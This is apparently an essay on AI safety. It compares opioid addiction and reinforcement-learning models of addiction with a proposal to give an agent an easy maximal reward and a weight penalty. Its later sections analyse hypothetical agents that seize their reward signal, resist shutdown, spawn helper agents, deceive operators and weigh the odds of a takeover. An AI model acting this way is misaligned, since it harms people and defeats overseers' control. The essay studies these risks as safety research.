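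This is only one patient, but her behaviour resembles reward tampering more closely than ordinary drug use does. It also shows an ambivalence that the idealised agents in the theory of tampering lack, since a hedonistic agent that can have the maximum reward does not ask anyone to take it away.

Unlike electrodes, opioids cause tolerance and withdrawal. Heroin and morphine act on the same receptors as the body's own painkillers. With repeated use, the nervous system adapts and the same dose has less effect. When the drug wears off, the adaptation remains and causes withdrawal symptoms: anxiety, sweating, aches, vomiting and diarrhoea. Users may then take the drug mainly to stop feeling ill. Tolerance fades during abstinence, so a person who relapses at their old dose may die.

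Opponent-process theory describes a similar pattern for pleasures in general. As *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts* summarises it, liking for a pleasant stimulus peaks quickly and then fades to a steady level, and removing the stimulus produces a negative response that also peaks.

Tolerance and withdrawal can occur without addiction. A hospital patient who takes morphine for several weeks may go through withdrawal without having sought the drug compulsively.

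### Wanting and liking

People with an addiction often want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain this by separating "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. They attribute wanting to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop looking for food and would starve without help, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths.

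The distinction matters for an artificial agent because reinforcement learning has an obvious counterpart to wanting but not to liking. Many learning algorithms store an estimate of how much reward each situation or action will lead to, and the agent goes for whichever has the highest estimate. Such an agent can pursue a goal relentlessly whether or not it enjoys anything.

Dopamine explains only part of drug reward. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence that both rats and people appraise heroin very differently from cocaine, and argues that models which attribute all drug reward to dopamine can hardly explain this. The difference is relevant here because BaseThreeDee's comparison is with opioids, while the best-known mathematical model of addiction starts from cocaine.

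### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

That model comes from Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in 2004. It builds on a theory in which short bursts of dopamine signal a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected. If we leave out delays and anything that happens after the reward, the rule for ordinary learning is

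δ = R − V

V ← V + ηδ

Here R is the reward, V is its learned value, δ is the prediction error and η is the learning rate. An unexpected reward raises V. Once V equals R, the error is zero and learning stops.

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal predicted it. Redish represents this with an extra quantity, D, and a rule that the error can never fall below it:

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

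The drug therefore always seems better than expected, and V rises with every dose. Suppose R = 1, D = 0.2, η = 0.5 and V starts at zero. The first dose gives an error of 1.2 and raises V to 0.6. The second gives an error of 0.6 and raises V to 0.9. The third gives an error of 0.3 and raises V to 1.05. At the fourth dose, R − V + D is only 0.15, so the rule sets the error to D, which is 0.2. From then on, each dose adds 0.1 to V.

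| Number of rewards received | Value of ordinary reward | Value of drug in Redish's model | Value of drug without the minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.75 | 1.20 |

The minimum is essential because without it, D only makes the reward larger, and the value settles at 1.2 (right-hand column). Redish's simulations used a much smaller D of 0.025, which changes behaviour more gradually. With that D and the learning rate used here, it would take 80 doses to raise the value by 1.

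The agent in the model chooses options in proportion to their learned values. If another activity's value has settled at 3, the agent picks the drug 37% of the time after 10 doses and 78% after 100, even though the other activity gives more reward. A valuable enough alternative can still limit drug use. If its value were 30, the agent would pick the drug only 26% of the time after 100 doses.

Redish used this to explain why people choose less cocaine when they can have more money instead, and why treatments that offer vouchers as an alternative to drugs have some success. The model predicts that vouchers work best early, before the drug's value has grown. It also predicts that experienced users will respond less to price, because a cost of 0.5 cancels half the value of an ordinary reward worth 1, but less than 5% of a drug value of 10.75.

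In Redish's model of addiction, the user makes a mistake, because the learned value of the drug no longer reflects its benefit. The economic theory of "rational addiction" instead holds that addicts maximise their own utility but give little weight to the distant benefits of quitting.

Redish doubted that the value could grow forever and suggested that dopamine might become less effective with use. If each dose makes dopamine 1% less effective, the value in the example levels off at a little under 11. The model also omits tolerance and withdrawal, so it covers only part of what BaseThreeDee's comparison brings to mind.

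### How the model fared

Redish's model makes the unusual prediction that cocaine should not show blocking. In blocking, a rat first learns that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from. With cocaine, the error in Redish's model never disappears. In the example above, it would always be at least 0.2, so the light would gain at least 0.1 in value each time.

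Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in two groups of rats. One group first learned to associate cocaine with a tone, while the other took cocaine without a signal. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. Afterwards the light served as a reward only for the rats that had first taken cocaine without a signal. In the other group, the tone had blocked learning about the light, contrary to the prediction.

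Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, found that rats press a lever less when a drug reward is smaller than they expected. This contradicts another consequence of the model, that an animal should never learn from a disappointing dose because the drug always seems better than expected.

Redish's model correctly predicts two bursts of dopamine in experienced animals, one at the cue and one at the drug itself. Phillips and colleagues had already found both in rats trained with cocaine. A direct effect of the drug on dopamine is therefore plausible, even though the model's rule for learning from dopamine seems to be wrong.

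*A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) keeps much of Redish's model but subtracts a baseline from the prediction error. The baseline is the agent's average reward plus an abnormal increase, which grows slowly with drug use and fades as the agent experiences natural rewards. In the numerical example, the drug's value stops rising once the baseline reaches 0.2, because the smallest possible error is then 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If the baseline goes higher, the drug's value can fall.

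This change lets the model reproduce blocking. It also makes natural rewards less valuable after long drug use, because the agent measures them against the same raised baseline. The agent becomes less willing to wait as well, because the baseline is subtracted at every step. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 after one step or 5 after ten. With a baseline of 0.1 per step, these are worth 0.9 and 4, so the agent waits. If the baseline rises to 0.5, they are worth 0.5 and 0, so it takes the smaller reward.

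In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, a shock before the drug deterred inexperienced users but not experienced ones. However, their model does not explain relapse. Once the drug stops coming, the states that led to it lose their value, so a cue should not revive the old behaviour. Redish pointed out a similar weakness in standard models of learning.

Both models concern cocaine. Much later, *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reported a direct test with an opioid. Lehmann and colleagues recorded from individual dopamine neurons in male rats that had learned which sounds signalled sugar and which signalled remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid. If drug cues gain value without limit, the neurons should respond more strongly to the drug sound. In 21 neurons, they found no significant difference in response, although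 the rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar.

A second experiment compared a sound that signalled water with one that signalled water plus remifentanil. The rats moved to the correct feeder faster after the drug sound, but their dopamine neurons had largely similar responses to the two sounds. In both experiments, rats with experience of the opioid had stronger dopamine responses to cues for natural rewards as well.

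Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids increase the response to rewarding cues generally, at least in the setting where the animal takes the drug. This would explain why animals given a choice do not always choose the drug. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, rats' work for cocaine fell sharply when the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each dose, but their work for sweetened water did not. Some of the lever-pressing before the wait was added probably came from the stimulant effect of cocaine building up in the body.

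There may also be more than one way to become addicted. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats addiction as a failure of the decision-making process, which can go wrong at several points. In the model from *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, a large prediction error persists without any direct effect on dopamine. The agent represents each state by how it expects to reach the reward, and it fails to update this representation when its behaviour changes. Its value estimates therefore stay wrong, and the reward keeps producing prediction errors. An artificial agent could have the same fault with an ordinary reward.

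### A drug for a computer player

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce addiction in an artificial agent. They used the game Snake, in which a snake grows longer as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or its own tail. They added a "drug" seed that gave more points than a healthy seed but made the snake grow faster, which left it less room to move.

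The agent used Q-learning and played on a board of 8 by 8 squares, starting with a snake four squares long. A healthy seed was worth 20 points and added one square. The researchers trained agents in three conditions, 20 times each:

| Condition | Points for a drug seed | Squares added by a drug seed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Small drug reward | 30 | 4 |
| Large drug reward | 120 | 8 |

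If an agent could fill the board perfectly, it would score more by eating healthy seeds than drug seeds. The 60 empty squares have room for 60 healthy seeds, worth 1,200 points, or at most seven and a half of the larger drug seeds, worth 900. Behzadan and colleagues defined addiction as pursuing short-term reward at the expense of this long-term total.

The baseline agents scored highest. Agents in both drug conditions settled at lower scores, and those with the larger drug reward did better than those with the smaller one. In tests, the agents in the drug conditions ate slightly more drug seeds than healthy seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents got stuck with a mediocre strategy and that more exploration might help.

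That explanation seems likely. The training scores plotted by Behzadan and colleagues stay below 200 points, so an agent that reliably ate two of the larger drug seeds would have scored 240 and beaten the baseline. The agents with the large drug reward were therefore bad at getting even quick points, rather than simply giving up a long game for them. This may be because a long snake makes the game harder to learn.

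The experiment also did not use Redish's mechanism. The drug seed gave a larger ordinary reward, which the agent could learn to predict exactly, and nothing kept the prediction error above zero. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addictive behaviour:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here k is the drug reward divided by the healthy reward, γ is the discount factor, n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. They state that the large drug reward satisfied the condition. But with k = 6 and γ = 0.9, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. The drug seed would have to give more than 1,100 points to meet it.

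The condition is sufficient for addiction but not necessary. The experiment showed that a tempting reward can make an agent worse at its game, but it did not test for craving, a growing preference for the drug, or a return to it after abstinence.

### The reward and the penalty compared with addiction

BaseThreeDee's proposal has two parts, and they resemble addiction in different ways. The table compares each part with the main features of opioid addiction.

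| Feature of addiction | Large unlocked reward | Higher weight-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Other pursuits lose out | Yes, if the agent seeks reward | Possibly, if unused skills fade |
| Learned value exceeds the benefit | No | No |
| Abilities decline | Only through lack of practice | Yes |
| Cues set off craving | Partly, since cues for the reward gain value | No |
| Tolerance | No | No |
| Withdrawal | No | No |
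| Relapse after abstinence | Possibly, if the preference survives | No |

The nearest thing to tolerance is that an agent under a higher penalty needs a larger reward to behave as decisively as before. The policy with one weight, for example, chose the diamond 84% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 57% at λ = 1. To get back to 84% at λ = 1, the developers would have to make the rewards ten times as large. But this effect depends only on the current penalty, whereas an opioid user's tolerance grows with repeated doses and fades with abstinence.

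The same example suggests that an opioid and a weight-norm penalty could have opposite effects. If Lehmann and colleagues are right, an opioid strengthens the response to rewards in general. Larger rewards make the one-weight policy more decisive, while a higher penalty makes it less decisive.

Withdrawal has no counterpart either. If the developers stopped giving the unlocked reward, an agent that learned from prediction errors would at first receive less than it predicted. With a learned value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, its errors would be −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, shrinking towards zero as its prediction fell. An opioid user feels ill even when they know that no dose is coming, because the illness comes from the body's adaptation to the drug rather than from a wrong expectation. Lowering the penalty would not cause anything like withdrawal, and it might improve the agent's performance.

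A penalised network could "relapse" by recovering its old skills through retraining. It would then return to the behaviour the developers wanted to remove, but this would undo the supposed addiction rather than renew it.

### What each part contributes

The two parts of the proposal are easiest to separate by imagining an agent that receives only one of them.

| | Penalty unchanged | Penalty raised |
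|---|---|---|
| No unlocked goal | The original agent | A weaker agent with its old goals |
| Unlocked goal | A capable agent absorbed in a new goal | The agent BaseThreeDee hopes for |

Only the reward gives the agent a new goal. The penalty alone would leave the agent's existing goals unchanged and make it worse at achieving them.

The reward also attracts the agent without the distortion in Redish's model. In the earlier example, ordinary work was worth 60 and the unlocked goal 100, so an agent that maximises reward is right to prefer the unlocked goal. It would switch again if it later found something worth 150, though no such option could exist if the unlocked goal already gave the maximum possible reward. An addict in Redish's model may reject the better option because the drug's learned value has become too high.

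Developers who wanted something closer to Redish's drug could change the learning rule rather than λ. Many reinforcement learning systems include a critic, a network that predicts the return, and train the policy on the difference between the actual return and the prediction. Developers could keep that difference at or above some amount D whenever the agent collected the unlocked reward. The agent would then favour the goal more strongly each time, and might keep pursuing it even when something else gave more reward. This would not work on an agent that plans directly from an accurate reward function, since such an agent does not rely on learned values. It would also make the agent willing to accept ever greater losses for the goal, including harm to other people.

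A higher penalty on the critic would make the agent underestimate the value of its goal, whereas a drug makes its user overestimate the drug's value. Suppose one weight in the critic stores the value of the unlocked goal, which is really 100. By the formula for a weight with h = 10, a penalty of λ = 1 would hold the prediction at about 91, and λ = 10 would hold it at 50. With λ = 10, the reward would exceed the prediction by 50 every time, and learning could not cancel this prediction error, as in Redish's model. But the learned value would stay at 50, because the penalty would lower it as fast as the error raised it.

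### Losing the ability to reason

The penalty addresses a difference between addicts and artificial agents. Ring and Orseau compare their reward maximiser's use of the delusion box, which lets it fake its rewards, with human drug use. They point out that, unlike a human user, the agent can still think clearly and find out what is happening around it. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which blind themselves to the world, resemble human users more closely.

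Mir-Montazeri, a doctor on a psychiatric ward, and Kirchner point out that addicts' thinking tends to get worse as the addiction progresses, which limits the harm they can do. Artificial agents lack this limit by default. A weight-norm penalty would be an attempt to supply it, but it is doubtful whether the penalty would remove the right abilities.

A footnote in the same essay also suggests giving the AI less computing power as its accumulated reward rises. This resembles BaseThreeDee's idea but would be easier to control. If the developers halved an agent's computing power, a hash search would take twice as long, whatever the agent's weights. They would not have to keep training the agent or work out which weights held which skill. But a slower agent would still have all its skills and could get round the limit by using other computers.

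The rest of the essay gives reasons to doubt that an agent with a fixation is easy to manage. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe Dave, a composite patient who started using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14. He repeatedly came home in tears and persuaded his family that he had changed, then disappeared a few days later with their money and valuables. They argue that addicts become resourceful and deceptive because they need help from people who don't want them to take drugs, and the easiest way to get shelter, money or a prescription is to appear to share those people's goals.

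They compare this behaviour with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of five things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal. They argue that addicts pursue three of them: acquiring resources, improving their methods and protecting their existing goal. They admit that the evidence for protecting the goal is weak, since drug culture may protect it without any individual intending this. Addicts do not seem to seek greater intelligence, presumably because it is hard to get.

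The essay relies on clinical experience and analogy, and most people who use drugs are not like Dave. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner also warn that human addicts could be a misleading guide to AI. But the example is enough to refute the idea that losing interest in everything else makes someone harmless or inept. Addiction can narrow a person's goals long before it impairs the abilities they use to pursue them. For the penalty to help, it would have to weaken an agent's ability to deceive people and acquire resources before the agent had much reason to do either.

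The closest medical parallel to the proposal may be methadone, an opioid that doctors give to some heroin users because it causes less euphoria and does less harm. It also binds tightly to the same receptors, so heroin taken afterwards has less effect. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner consider offering an AI a less harmful substitute for a dangerous goal, which is roughly the purpose of the unlocked goal. A reward already at its maximum would have a similar blocking effect, since no other source could add to it. Methadone reduces heroin's effect without disabling the patient, and many people taking it hold jobs and look after families. The parallel therefore supports the harmless reward but gives no reason to add the weight-norm penalty.

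### Competing drives

The woman with the brain electrode wanted the current and also wanted her family to keep it from her. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes this kind of ambivalence to people having many drives. The appeal of a drug competes with the appeal of friendship, comfort, curiosity and much else, so a person can want the drug and want to stop wanting it. An artificial agent may have no competing drives. Byrnes makes this point about a scheme to motivate an AI with a reward button, in which the designers would first remove its other drives. He compares the removal to clinical depression, in which everything a person used to enjoy loses its appeal.

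Whether a trained agent has competing drives depends on its training. An agent built to maximise a single reward has other drives only where they help it get that reward. A language model trained on many tasks may have learned to pursue several goals, and a large new reward would not remove them immediately. If later training on the unlocked goal erased them, the agent would become more single-minded than most human addicts.

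Treatment for addiction depends most on the patient's motivation. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner say that hardly anybody stays sober without wanting to, and that most patients relapse within ten years even after successful treatment. One method, motivational interviewing, asks patients to choose cards naming the things they value, such as love or honesty, and to discuss how these fit with their drug use. An agent that valued only the unlocked reward would have no other values to give it a reason to change. Its developers could still retrain it, but without its cooperation.

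## Would an agent absorbed in an easy reward be harmless?

An agent that already receives the largest possible reward can still lose it. Its operators might stop the reward, change the agent's code or switch it off. BaseThreeDee's proposal is safe only if the agent has little reason to prevent this or is unable to.

### Survival as the only aim

An agent in Ring and Orseau's first model could fake its rewards with the delusion box at no risk, because nothing in the model could harm it. Ring and Orseau then placed the agent's code inside the environment, where other things could rewrite it, and compared a reward maximiser that has a delusion box with a "survival agent", which scores 1 at each step when its code is still the original and 0 when it isn't.

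They argue that the two agents behave identically. While its code is intact, the reward maximiser programs the box to give it a reward of 1. Once something has changed its code, it stops doing this and its reward is 0. It therefore earns 1 in the same steps as the survival agent. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they rank all plans in the same order. If they count the next 100 steps and somebody will rewrite their code after 40, each expects a total of 40 and would gain 60 by preventing the rewrite.

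The argument depends on some special assumptions:

- The agent's code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero.
- The agent still receives accurate information about the world, including its true reward, in the rest of its observations. Faking the reward therefore doesn't blind it to threats.
- The agent knows exactly how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn this to end up behaving in the same way, but they don't prove it.

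The simpleton case is the most relevant here. If the altered code left the box set to 1, the reward maximiser would receive full reward whatever happened to its code, so it would have no reason to protect that code. Such an agent resists a change only if the change would reduce its reward. Most real interventions probably would, since operators who find an agent collecting undeserved reward will usually want to stop it.

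A survival agent isn't necessarily aggressive. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, an action deletes the agent's code for a single step, and the agent eventually gives up that action for good. But they also suggest that an agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box undisturbed, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Everitt and colleagues (2016) point out that even computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents, can be hard to stop.

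### Securing the reward against people

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can control its own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop the argument in more detail, focusing on an agent that has to work out its goal from its rewards.

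An agent that plays chess on a computer might get a reward for each win. Everything it has observed would fit two explanations, that the reward comes from winning or that it comes from the memory cell that records the wins. The agent can test this by writing a win into the cell during a game that it is losing. If the reward arrives, it comes from the cell. The designers wanted the agent to win at chess, but Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the goal was the reward signal itself.

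Cohen lists the argument's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the explanation that involves the physical reward signal.
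4. It can test the two explanations against each other cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent finds out it could get reward by controlling the signal. The fifth implies that it can probably gain that control, and the sixth implies that people probably can't stop it.

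The agent's next step would be to protect the signal. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent whose reward is a number it sees through a camera. Even when the camera shows a 1, the maximum reward, at every step, the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. According to a University of Oxford summary, this could leave people with no energy to grow food.

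### Replies to the argument

Turner's view that trained agents need not want reward is the most direct challenge. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only by finding out what produces reward in each game and then pursuing it. Once it has learned this strategy, it should consider using it elsewhere.

A commenter on the essay objected that an agent could understand where reward comes from and still not want it. Hibbard reasons similarly about methamphetamine. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motive makes no difference if the agent treats reward as the measure of success and acts accordingly. This is true, but an agent might treat reward that way only in games. Experiments on o3 suggest that some models do apply a concern with grading to new tasks, but the experiments did not test whether a model would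 defend its reward against people.

Other replies concern the agent's circumstances. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably have a strong bias towards the simple explanation, that reward comes from winning, but agents that do useful work in the real world are less likely to. Cohen also accepts that a "myopic" agent, one that cares only about the near future, may decide that the test is not worth running. Another of Cohen's designs keeps the agent and its operator in a sealed room during each episode, which ends if anything threatens the seal.

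The claim about energy needs a further assumption. More protection may always reduce the risk a little, but the agent will seek it only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. An agent with no other use for its time and resources might pursue even a very small benefit, provided the attempt didn't itself put the reward at risk.

Cohen's estimate of the overall risk is a personal judgement. In the essay, Cohen assigns deliberately generous probabilities to every way of avoiding catastrophe, such as effective laws or agents that break one of the six assumptions. These add up to 61%, which leaves at least 39% for catastrophe.

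BaseThreeDee's proposal makes the argument's first four assumptions unnecessary. They explain how an agent might come to pursue the reward signal instead of its intended task, but an agent that takes up the unlocked goal for its reward is already doing that. Developers would have to rely on the agent being impatient, confined or too weak to secure the reward.

### An agent that doesn't mind being switched off

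Everitt and colleagues consider a hedonistic agent that has changed its utility function to "return 1". They say that at worst it would care only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, but that it might also not care whether anyone shuts it down. They don't say when each outcome would occur.

Under their definitions, whether the agent would be harmless seems to depend on how it scores the time after a shutdown. The table shows what several events are worth to an agent whose utility function now always returns 1, with γ = 0.9. As in the earlier chess example, the old goal would give an average of 0.6 per step. The hedonistic agent again judges events by its future goal, and the realistic agent by its present one.

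| Event | Value to a hedonistic agent | Value to a realistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 10 | 10 |
| Somebody restores the old goal | 6 | 10 |
| Somebody switches it off, and time spent off counts as 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Somebody switches it off, and time spent off counts as 1 | 10 | 10 |

An agent will accept a shutdown if it scores the time afterwards as highly as the time before. Designers would have to build this in, because reinforcement learning programs usually treat the end of an episode as the end of all reward. Without this, an agent absorbed in an easy reward would resist being switched off more strongly than an agent on an ordinary reward, because it would lose more reward.

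### How much is it worth to guard a reward?

Even an agent that would lose everything in a shutdown may not bother to guard against one. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and there is a probability q at each step that it will lose the reward for good. Its expected return is

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

If the agent could make the reward perfectly safe, it would receive 1/(1 − γ). The table compares the two for q = 0.001, where the reward lasts 1,000 steps on average.

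| Discount factor γ | Return without guarding | Return if perfectly safe | Steps of reward it would give up to be safe | Chance of success it would need if failure loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10 | 0 | 99.1% |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 9 | 91% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 692 | 50% |

The fourth column assumes that the agent earns nothing while it prepares its defences and that nobody withdraws the reward in the meantime. The last column assumes that preparing them takes no time, but a failed attempt ends the reward immediately. An impatient agent has little reason to make the attempt in either case, while a very patient one would risk a failed attempt if its odds of success were slightly better than even.

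This result depends on the reward having a limit. If the agent could earn 2 per step by taking over more computers, it would have a reason to do so even if its present reward were perfectly safe. With the reward fixed at its maximum, extra resources are useful only for protecting it.

A short horizon has a similar effect to heavy discounting. An agent that counts only the next ten steps can never lose more than 10 units of reward, and it gains nothing from a defence that takes ten steps to build.

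An agent that discounts future reward enough to ignore distant threats could still resist an immediate one. A loss of reward that begins n steps from now reduces the agent's discounted return by γⁿ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the reduction is only 0.05 if the loss is 50 steps away, but 9 if the operators will switch the agent off at the next step.

No matter how impatient the agent is, it will also guard its reward if doing so sacrifices nothing and carries no risk. This is a particular problem when solving a puzzle once unlocks a constant stream of reward, because the agent then has no other use for its computing power. Making it work for each reward would keep it busy, but would again give it a reason to acquire more computers.

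### Paying an agent with a button

Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* discusses a simpler way to control an agent through an easy reward. The developers connect the agent's reward function to a physical button on a wall and offer to press it in return for work. Byrnes has in mind a future "brain-like" system that plans with a model of the world and learns the value of situations from reward.

The developers would first let the agent learn about the world, then remove or weaken its other drives. They would press the button while the agent watched on video, so that it learned to value the press. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough, just as a person who has eaten one delicious meal can plan a return to the restaurant. The developers would also have to keep their promises, so that the agent trusted them.

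Such an agent could do valuable work. Byrnes imagines giving it $100,000 and promising to press the button if it turns the money into $1 billion. The developers would wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants looked for fraud. The agent would have no interest in the developers' welfare, but it would behave well as long as that was the easiest way to get the button pressed.

Byrnes still calls this "a terrible plan". A sufficiently capable agent could seize the button or manipulate the people who press it, and would then want to remove anyone who might interfere. It might force people to keep pressing the button, or build a robot to press it. Byrnes considers using the agent to find a better method of alignment before that happens, but expects that the agent would find it easier to escape. A second agent could criticise the first one's plans, but both would benefit from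 gaining control of the buttons.

BaseThreeDee's agent would have less reason to rebel than Byrnes's. Byrnes's developers withhold the reward to get work done, so their agent can gain both more reward and more security by taking the button. BaseThreeDee's agent already receives the maximum reward, so it would gain only security. This difference disappears if the developers start to withdraw the unlocked reward.

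Byrnes also quotes a scheme from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that would make security less valuable to the AI. The developers reward the AI with tokens, which are secret number sequences they can destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom supposes that a rebellious AI has at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and a cooperative one less than 1%.

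Cooperating is only slightly better than rebelling. Suppose that failure ends the supply of tokens and that a successful rebellion secures all of them. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.98 of the remaining utility. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone, and slightly more with later tokens included. If cooperation carried a 3% risk, rebellion could be the better choice. Bostrom warns that the AI might reasonably doubt its operators, who could change their minds or become unable to supply the tokens. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI a precise utility function of this kind.

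### Giving an agent what it wants

"The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences" (2026) concerns less ambitious agents that developers want to keep using. If an agent mainly wants a high score from its grader, developers can give it one after every task unless they catch it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work would give it a reason to keep trying.

Suppose an agent expects an average reward of 0.6 from ordinary work, 1 from a successful takeover and 0 from a failed one. It has a reason to attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 60%. If the developers give it a reward of 1 for cooperating, and it is 97% sure that they will keep doing so, it has a reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 97%. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the agent's trust in the developers, and its author recommends that developers keep their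 promises even during experiments.

The developers would try to learn what an agent wants by offering it choices between different payments and gambles, but this could be difficult. In a trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity in one of two conversations and declined to choose in the other.

The author also describes more serious limits. An agent vastly more powerful than humanity might take over no matter what people offer it. An agent might hide a second, more ambitious goal. If 90% of its motivation is a desire for reward and 10% is a desire for power, then once the desire for reward is satisfied, the desire for power could determine nearly everything it does. The agent might also become lazy, though the author thinks some further training could correct this.

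BaseThreeDee's unlocked goal would have the same problem with a hidden second goal, and its reward wouldn't depend on good behaviour. Making reward depend on good behaviour gives developers some control, because the agent risks losing its reward if it misbehaves. But it also gives the agent a reason to make sure developers can never stop the reward. Because these effects come together, satiation is most useful while the agent is too weak to free itself.

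### Golden handcuffs

A high reward could also make an agent cautious. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent, based on AIXI, whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent thinks a much worse reward, −L, is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and thinks it could lose a great deal.

The agent normally follows the plan with the highest expected reward. If even the best plan's expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted "mentor", which may be a person or another AI system. Suppose p is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that it will receive −L at every step from now on. Its expected value, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, is at most

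1 − (L + 1)p

This reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1), so a 20% chance of disaster is enough to bring in a mentor when L = 9, and a 0.2% chance is enough when L = 999.

The agent also lets mentors take over at random times so it can learn from them. The chance of starting such a session falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

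Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. The agent can't rule out that a new event will bring permanent disaster, and it gives more weight to events that a short computer program can describe. If L is large enough, the agent will never cause such an event through its own planning before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the shortest description of the event doubles the L required, so 20 extra bits multiply it by about a million.

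Fear of novelty keeps this agent from dangerous plans, because seizing power would be unprecedented. It does so even though the agent has a great deal to lose and might therefore seem to have a strong reason to guard its reward. BaseThreeDee's agent would not have this fear, and a large reward would not create it unless the agent already believed that something far worse was possible.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is impossible to compute exactly. It would also avoid harmless new achievements that its mentors couldn't manage, and the proof is no help if a mentor behaves badly. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

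### Will the agent weaken in time?

A weight-norm penalty could make BaseThreeDee's agent safer by removing the abilities it would need to protect its reward, but only if it removed them before the agent used them. In the earlier calculation, an unused weight took 4,600 training steps to fall to 1% of its size at λ = 10. Reinforcement learning agents often take many actions before each training step. At 1,000 actions per step, the agent could take 4.6 million actions before the weight shrank that far, while the break-ins in the earlier examples took between 30 and 400 actions.

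An agent may also need to act only once. Cohen argues that a system people can switch off could first set up a "helper agent" to secure its reward. The helper would carry on after the original had stopped. Likewise, the helper would keep its abilities when the developers shrank the original agent's weights.

Developers could avoid this race by moving the agent into a sealed simulation as soon as it unlocked the goal, and releasing it only after it had lost its other skills. But developers with that much control over the agent could simply switch it off.

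BaseThreeDee's suggestion that the agent might earn its largest reward by "turning off" is more promising. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a guaranteed reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100. If the developers give the agent a single reward of 120 for switching itself off, it should do so immediately, because waiting one more step would reduce the value to 1 + 0.99 × 120 = 119.8.

The reward must also be final. If the developers could take it back later, the agent would have a reason to prevent this before it switched off. A larger reward also makes the puzzle more tempting beforehand. Raising the reward from 100 to 120 has the same effect on the agent's choice as making the puzzle 18 steps shorter, so the developers would have to make the puzzle harder to compensate.

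Once the agent has switched itself off, it can't use its remaining skills, so its designers would not need to raise the weight-norm penalty. Shrinking its weights would matter only if somebody planned to start it again.
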